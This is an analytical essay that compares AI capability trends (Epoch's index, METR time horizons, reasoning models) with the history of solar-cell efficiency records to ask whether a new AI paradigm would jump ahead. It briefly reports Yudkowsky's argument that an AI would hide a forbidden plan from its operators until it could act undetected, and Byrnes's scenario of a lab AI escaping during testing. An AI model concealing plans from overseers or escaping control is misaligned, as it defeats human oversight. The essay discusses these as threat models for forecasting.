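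Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 103 transformers and 127 other models. They estimated that the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of the field's progress in algorithms. By this measure, the transformer did not cause a large jump, and the rate of progress did not clearly change after 2017.

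But the size of its advantage depends on how much computing the developers use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

Loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1.9 is the estimated part that no model can remove. C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, A is a constant, and α measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. Transformers had the larger α. To find their advantage, one asks how much computing each design needs to reach the same loss:

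LSTM's computing ÷ transformer's computing ∝ C^(1 − α_LSTM ÷ α_transformer)

If the two exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. Since they differ, it keeps growing:

| Scale | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Small models with a loss target of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Same experiments, harder target of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Computing used in 2017 | about 77 times |
| Computing used in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) | about 1,300 times |

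The 2023 value includes a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage grows by 63% when computing grows 4.1-fold, the average yearly increase for notable models. A tenfold increase in computing therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.2. If the same curve is extended to smaller amounts of computing, the two designs are equal at roughly 10¹³ operations, a hundredth of the computing used for the smallest transformers in the comparison. Researchers who tested both designs on small models would have seen a useful improvement, but far less than a thousandfold one.

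This also explains why the transformer left no large step on charts against time. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues found, a 77-fold advantage equals only about four years of progress. Part of that advantage arrived gradually as training budgets grew, so one invention can look like years of steady progress in algorithms. The choice of comparison matters as much as it did for Varian's solar cell of 1989. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers with a "mixture of experts", which use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year as budgets rise, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so there is no growth by that comparison.

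The value for 2023 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many billions. A small error in either exponent would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments are stronger evidence that the advantage grows than of its exact size.

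### Reasoning models on Epoch's index

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the kinds of steps that led to correct answers become more likely. These models are still transformers that first learned from large amounts of text, so the new method adds to the old one, much as a perovskite layer adds to a silicon cell.

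The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests. A model needs at least four scores to be included, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the AI models together. A good score on a hard benchmark counts for more, and two AI models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch's similar index for mathematics uses this formula:

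Chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Two analyses by Epoch give similar rates:

| Data up to | Points per year before | Points per year after |
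|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8 (90% interval 6 to 11) | 15 (90% interval 13 to 18) |
| September 2026 | 6 | 14 |

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. It dates the change of slope to April 2024, with an interval ending in August, just before the first reasoning models appeared. However, the two fitted lines had to meet, so a sudden step in September can make the estimated date earlier. Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

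o1-mini scored 136.6, a small step up from the best earlier model's 130. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, which put o1-mini less than a year ahead of their trend. At the slower pace between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was about two years ahead. o1-mini would have needed more than 190 points to be ten years ahead, about 30 more than the best model of mid-2026 scored. The steeper slope that followed mattered more than the initial step. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, about 19 points above an extension of the old line, or three years of progress at the old rate.

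It is harder to say how much of this the new training method caused. Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models is nearly the same as comparing later models with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also notes that developers began to use more computing for each answer at about the same time. One later result fits the idea that reasoning was important. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version built for quick answers, scored 143.6 in May 2026, almost exactly on the extended trend line for non-reasoning models, while GPT-5.5 itself scored 158.7.

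The same report compared eight possible curves on four measures of progress, fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three measures, two separate lines did best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. On the fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes of slope.

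### Reasoning models on METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in detail:

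Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs and s is the steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, which the model usually finishes much faster than a person. Horizons at higher reliability are shorter. When s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

The first reasoning model hardly raised this record. On the original version of the measure, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. A month later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning training reached 30 minutes. In December 2024, o1 reached 39 minutes, and reasoning models have led since. Each value is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so the order of these early models is not certain.

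The later rise was much faster. The table gives the time in which the best horizon doubled, before and after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026:

| Period | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 210 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With the models added in February 2026, the doubling time since 2023 became 123 days (interval 100 to 149), according to *AGI Progress Journal*. The periods overlap, so the table understates the difference between the years before and after 2024. Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Epoch's earlier analysis found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, while its April 2026 report found a slope two to three times steeper.

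Progress up to August 2025 was less abrupt than many people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been good arguments for a time horizon of about eight hours by that month, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He judged that progress had sped up by perhaps 50%, without any very large jumps.

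*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that the time horizon of models that had to answer without written reasoning doubled about half as fast as METR's. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and the researchers conclude that most gains since then came from reasoning that models write out. However, Redwood's questions differ from METR's software tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

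*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do less well where success depends on judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. The steeper trends may therefore overstate how much progress has sped up in other kinds of work.

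### How AI charts differ from the solar chart

A solar cell near its theoretical limit has little room to improve, but a model that reaches a benchmark's ceiling can keep improving, because that ceiling is a limit of the test. By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the models it tested. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned on its page that values above 16 hours were unreliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the others relied on estimates.

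The units on AI charts are also less secure than those on the solar chart. The 2008 revision of the solar measurement standard moved the silicon record by only 0.3 percentage points. When METR changed its tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

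Equal steps on such a scale may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of this easier range during 2024, so a trend that starts in that year probably exaggerates the improvement in ability.

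Another difference is that an AI chart combines better methods with more computing. A language model usually improves when its developer spends more on training, and budgets have grown about fourfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes part of the recent pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small share of total computing. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when that share will be too large to keep growing so quickly. A record solar cell, by contrast, can be smaller than a fingernail, and making it larger does not make it more efficient. Solar research has a similar problem, since the number of researchers on perovskites grew along with their efficiency, but the extra effort went into finding better cells rather than building bigger ones.

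The solar chart can include certified laboratory cells that are not for sale, while the public AI charts mostly cover released models. Companies use stronger models internally, so gradual improvement inside a company can look like a jump on the day of release. METR does not claim that its list is complete, and it skips some releases for lack of capacity.

Outsiders can sometimes see unpublished evidence, as METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. In Epoch's public data, Anthropic's best score rose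 about 1.7 times as fast from late September 2025 to June 2026 as in the year and a half before, which is slightly below METR's estimate but consistent with it. The best score of any company rose only about 1.2 times as fast. Readers cannot check the assessment fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

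## Would a new AI paradigm start behind or jump ahead?

The developers of reasoning models kept the language model and added to it. A more radical change would replace it with a different kind of AI. Some people who study AI expect such a replacement to start behind and catch up gradually, as perovskites did. Others expect it to go from obscure to far more capable than any other AI within a year or two.

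### The case for starting behind

The best-known defender of gradual change is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback. In 2018 he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects.

A new method usually performs worse at first because the established one has had years of refinement. If the new method improves quickly, people notice and invest in it, and in a valuable field they do so well before it overtakes the old one. Users switch once it is slightly better. The best available performance can therefore rise smoothly even when the two methods have nothing in common. For example, the early cars that competed with horses were only a little better than horses, even though cars did not develop from them.

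A small group can surprise a small field, but it rarely gets far ahead in one that already has thousands of researchers and billions of dollars in funding, because others soon copy its work. The main exception is a large private project that keeps quiet until its method works.

Perovskites fit this description well. The first cells were less than a sixth as efficient as the best silicon cells. By 2015, three years before tandems passed silicon, researchers were publishing about 1,300 papers a year on perovskite cells. The first tandem to pass silicon was 0.6 percentage points more efficient.

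Critics of the continuity argument point out that solar panels did not evolve from an older source of energy, and that no earlier trend would have predicted their invention. Defenders answer that people then had decades to watch solar panels improve before the technology could compete. Both claims can be true, because a technology can appear suddenly and then improve slowly.

The solar record is less reassuring about what happens after the crossover. The record for cells built on silicon has risen seven times as fast since tandems took it over, without a single jump. AI progress would have to speed up by a similar amount, about eightfold, if it made little progress for eight years and a new method then achieved in one year what people had expected from all eight. Defenders of continuity consider such a speedup unlikely because the arrival of transformers did not clearly change the pace of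 AI progress.

### The case for a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since long before language models, answered Christiano's argument point by point in 2021. He accepts that every powerful AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, but objects that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they cannot travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. An hour before its first chain reaction, the first nuclear reactor was almost able to start one but produced practically no power.

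On this view, some quantity always changes smoothly, but it may not be the one people care about. Yudkowsky's example is a threshold in an AI's incentives. A system that could hide only 95% of a forbidden plan from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of it and then act, so nobody watching its behaviour would see a gradual increase.

A weak start may also make the later rise faster. While a method is worse than its rivals, few people work on it, so many easy improvements remain when researchers switch to it. Perovskites support this, since their efficiency rose fastest in the years when the field grew from one paper to more than a thousand a year.

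The most detailed recent case for a jump comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better than humans at essentially everything. He expects somebody to discover a different and fairly simple learning algorithm, similar to that of the human cortex. His estimates for this algorithm are extreme:

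| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Research between the first impressive version and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time for that research | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware to train a human-level system | about one gaming graphics card |
| Length of a training run | perhaps a couple of weeks |
| Use by the public before superintelligence | probably none |

The brain is his main evidence. It has to develop from a rather small genome, and it lets people found companies and invent sciences that did not exist when it evolved. Some learning algorithm can therefore do these things.

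Byrnes also explains why the last stretch should be short. Language models quickly gain useful abilities by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

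Christiano's supporters could reply that developers would make up for a weak algorithm by running it faster, making it larger and running more copies, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answers that slow progress requires a bottleneck that allows impressive results but prevents superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one.

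### How the solar record bears on Byrnes's argument

Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. The perovskite solar cell might belong on his list. Weber made methylammonium lead iodide in 1978, and dye-cell researchers had suitable porous films from 1991. Nobody reported combining them until 2009, so a much better material apparently went unused for 18 years in a field that was looking for one.

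The later history fits Byrnes's argument less well. By Dale and Scarpulla's counts, perovskites reached 20% to 24% efficiency within about 10,000 papers. If each paper took even a tenth of a person-year, that would be up to 1,000 person-years, far above Byrnes's range. A long series of small problems, such as uneven films, moving ions and poor surfaces, also held back progress. Few people could have listed these problems in 2009, so being unable to name a bottleneck in advance is weak evidence that there won't be one.

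Byrnes could reply that software is easier to improve than a crystal. A programmer can change a line and test it within minutes, and every copy of a program is identical. His estimate also leaves out the work before the first impressive result. These are reasonable answers, but they depend on how AI differs from solar cells, so the solar record cannot show whether they are right.

One of his examples is already out of date. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, to show that a large reward does not guarantee a quick solution. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, to 76,000. His general point stands, because the prize had still gone unclaimed for many years. But helping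 to prove the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond the role he expected for language models, which was to remain everyday research tools comparable to search engines.

### Would a new paradigm simply continue the old trend?

A third possibility is that a change of paradigm would be barely noticeable. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI forecasting, disputes the view that human-level general intelligence must be far off if language models cannot reach it. He accepts for the sake of argument that they cannot.

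His estimate of when the next paradigm will arrive relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that one does not understand. It predicts that something that has lasted T years will last about another T. Alexander's numbers match this formula:

Chance of a change within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. In 2008, III-V tandems had led the solar chart in ordinary sunlight for 19 years, so the formula would have given a 49% chance that another family would replace them by 2026. None has, an outcome to which the formula would have given a 51% chance.

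Alexander also expects companies to ignore new paradigms while larger language models keep giving better results. If the improvement stopped, they would try the alternatives they already had, and progress would continue from where it left off at about the same rate. The best forecast would be the existing trend, whichever method continued it.

The post does not mention solar cells, but the record for cells built on silicon continued from roughly where silicon had stopped, as Alexander would predict, though at a different rate. Perovskite researchers also did not wait for silicon to stall. They had been working on tandems for three years when the first one took the lead, and silicon kept improving afterwards.

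### The ceiling

Even a perfect single-junction cell would be only 16% more efficient than the gallium arsenide record, so the absence of a jump in that record is weak evidence about whether a new AI paradigm would jump ahead.

Tandems are a fairer test because they had more room to jump ahead. Their theoretical limit of about 43% was two-thirds higher than the 2015 silicon record. Even so, the first perovskite-silicon tandem was only about half as efficient as the best silicon cell. In this case, the difficulty of making the device prevented a jump, not the theoretical limit.

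Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. Byrnes lists several ways to exceed the human brain, including more neurons, higher speed, and copies that share what they have learned. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains that a good engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet aircraft in advance, because engineers understand how ramjets work. Researchers know much less about why larger models keep getting better, so they cannot calculate where the improvement will end.

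### Computing power and other inheritances

Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Developers have now built the data centres, so a new AI method invented in 2030 could have enormous computing power almost at once.

Perovskite cells also inherited much from dye cells, but they started at 3.8% efficiency because nobody knew how to make a good perovskite film. A new AI method would inherit chips, training data and software, but its developers would still have to learn what makes it work.

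The inheritance matters more in AI, however, because some methods gain an advantage as they grow, an effect with no equivalent in solar cells. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor increased about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in computing. If a new method behaved the same way, and a company went straight from small experiments to a training run a million times larger, the method's advantage would grow about 110-fold. At the yearly 2.8-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, that equals four to five years of algorithmic progress. This is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it could arrive in a single training run.

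Caution would probably slow the company down. The largest training runs are expensive, so developers usually test a method at several intermediate sizes first. Those tests would give the company some warning, but might not warn anyone else.

In Byrnes's scenario, a human-level system would need only one graphics card, so existing chips could run a vast number of copies immediately. Better solar cells would still have to be manufactured panel by panel.

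### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models help to develop AI, whereas better solar cells do not help anyone invent solar cells. This difference became much more important in 2026.

METR found that AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, as Mowshowitz summarises. Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before it contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that it already has, and points out that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

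Christiano now expects very rapid change. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. His main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, and he sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth, according to quotations in Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

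This is consistent with the argument that each AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, because a smooth curve can be very steep. But it is hard to reconcile with a gradualist forecast that Byrnes quotes, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, and the economy would need time to reach that rate.

Faster research would leave less warning before a new AI paradigm overtook the existing one. Perovskite-silicon tandems took a little over three years to go from the first published cell to passing silicon. The same progress would take about 20 months if research ran twice as fast, and four months if it ran ten times as fast. The new method would still start behind, but governments and competitors would have little time to react.

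Automated researchers would speed up progress on language models too. Silicon's gains since 2022 delayed the point at which perovskites matched it, and further gains in language models could delay their replacement in the same way. Whether a new paradigm would gain more than language models depends on what automated researchers are good at. It would fall further behind if they mainly refine existing methods, but catch up sooner if they can easily find and test unfamiliar ideas. METR's findings are about the overall pace, so they don't show which of these would happen.

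### Secret results and early release

Solar companies keep their recipes secret but advertise their certified efficiencies, so the public could watch perovskites approach silicon year by year.

AI companies often keep both the method and the result to themselves. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it made its redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A promising new method would be that kind of information, so outsiders might not hear of it until it was finished.

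Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. But it reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what it meant. A solar cell's efficiency certificate is less open to interpretation. AI abilities are also becoming harder to measure even for public models, as Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their November update.

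The public can get little warning of a new AI paradigm. The first reasoning models on Epoch's index already scored higher than every earlier model when OpenAI released them, so outsiders never saw them below the record. Their lead was small, which supports the prediction that a new method would overtake the old one narrowly. The prediction that people would notice the new method beforehand failed, at least for those who relied on published scores.

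Solar cells also take longer to go from a record to a product. An AI company can sell access to a model on the day it announces the model. Oxford PV announced its first shipment of tandem panels in 2024, nine years after the first perovskite-silicon tandem and six years after the company's own cell passed silicon. Most of the delay came from durability and manufacturing.

The risk from AI may begin before a product goes on sale, contrary to what this comparison assumes. An AI could be dangerous without a user interface, regulatory approval or a reliable supply chain, and in Byrnes's scenario it could escape while its developers were still testing it. Unlike a laboratory solar cell, which has no effect on the electricity supply, a laboratory AI could affect the outside world if it had internet access.

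### A case chosen for its speed

Perovskites are a poor guide to how quickly an average new method improves, because people discuss them for having risen faster than any other solar material. Dye-sensitised cells and kesterite did far worse, and most candidates never reach the chart. Without evidence that a promising new AI method is improving unusually fast, the best guess is that it will fail.

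On the question of jumps, choosing the fastest-rising material in half a century of records makes the case stronger evidence for continuity than a random choice would, though only within photovoltaics. If even perovskites passed silicon by less than a percentage point, slower risers are unlikely to have passed it by more. Other fields have had real jumps, and about a quarter of the technologies in Sempere's rough survey had a big one.

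### Two ways to misread a new method

Imagine a forecaster in 2015 who wanted to know when single-junction perovskite cells would overtake silicon. The perovskite record was 20.1% and had risen by 2.7 points a year. The silicon record was 25.6% and had risen by about 0.1 points a year since 1989. If both lines stayed straight, the date would follow from a simple formula:

Years until overtaking = gap between the records ÷ difference between their slopes

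The gap was 5.5 points and the difference in slope 2.6 points a year, which gives about two years.

| Approach in 2015 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Follow only the best score | No challenger in sight |
| Extend both lines | Perovskites overtake in 2017 |
| Let perovskites close 13% of the gap to a 32% limit each year | Perovskites overtake around 2021 |
| What happened | Nearly level in July 2026, silicon ahead again in September |

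The first approach missed perovskites, including the tandem record of 35.5%. The second was wrong by at least nine years. Knowing the ceiling helped, but the third forecast was still more than five years early, partly because perovskites improved more slowly after 2019 and partly because silicon got better.

Tandems would have misled a forecaster in the same way. They gained about four percentage points a year between 2015 and 2018. At that rate, they would have reached their theoretical limit of 43% in 2022, but the actual record reached only 35.5% in 2026.

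Someone watching AI could miss a new method by looking only at the top of a leaderboard, where methods that are still weak do not appear. They could also overestimate a new method by assuming that if it improved tenfold in one year, it will do so again.

Recent AI forecasts have more often underestimated progress. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were also too low. Alexander describes a paper from early 2026 that predicted METR's time horizons would flatten, but the next model landed above the predicted curve.

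Steep forecasts of AI progress have also overshot, but by less than the perovskite line did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI progress accelerating sharply. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. From 2015 to 2025, perovskite efficiency rose by only 27% of the gain that a straight line predicted. Since the AI forecasts cover less than two years, the comparison may look different later. The solar case is a reason to distrust a steep line near a known limit, but AI as a whole has no known limit.

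### What to watch

The rate of improvement within a family is the earliest useful signal. Perovskites were still far behind silicon when they more than doubled their efficiency between 2011 and 2013, five years before a tandem took the lead. In AI, the equivalent is to train a new method at several sizes and compare how quickly it and a transformer improve with more computing. Suppose the new method is ten times less efficient than a transformer in small experiments, but gains on it 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in computing. It would draw level after roughly an 800-fold increase, even though a single small test would make it look hopeless.

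Effort is easier to observe from outside, because some spending and hiring is visible even when results are secret. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes large investments in alternatives such as world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI. World models learn to predict how an environment behaves, and neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules. These investments are also evidence against Alexander's expectation that companies will neglect new paradigms while scaling works, although some of the money may come from investors outside the leading companies.

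Funding alone shows only that people are hopeful, as they were about dye-sensitised cells. Progress per unit of effort is more informative, and in AI, effort includes computing power as well as researchers' work. A method that improves because its budget has grown a hundredfold may soon slow down, while one that improves on a constant budget could still benefit from more funding. Byrnes would add that the most dangerous method might need so little money that no rise in funding would reveal it.

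Knowing how far a method is from its own limit, and not just from the maximum score on a test, helps us judge how long it can keep improving quickly. Byrnes thinks imitation of human text is limited by what humans already know, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may be limited by the supply of such tasks. Nobody has calculated these limits as Shockley and Queisser did for solar cells.

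The last signal is whether the new method can be combined with the old one. A forecaster who compared perovskite and silicon only as separate materials would have noticed the challenge to silicon's 2018 record seven years late. In AI, a new learning method might take the lead as part of a language model long before it could compete alone. The change would then be more gradual, because the hybrid would be useful early and developers would have a reason to release it. Byrnes's brain-like system might be harder to combine with a language model because it would not learn by imitation, but nobody has shown that the two approaches are incompatible.

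Perovskite was useful in combination with silicon even while its overall efficiency was lower, because it made better use of blue and green light. If a new AI method had a similar strength, an average score would hide it, so the best tests for it are the tasks on which language models are weakest.
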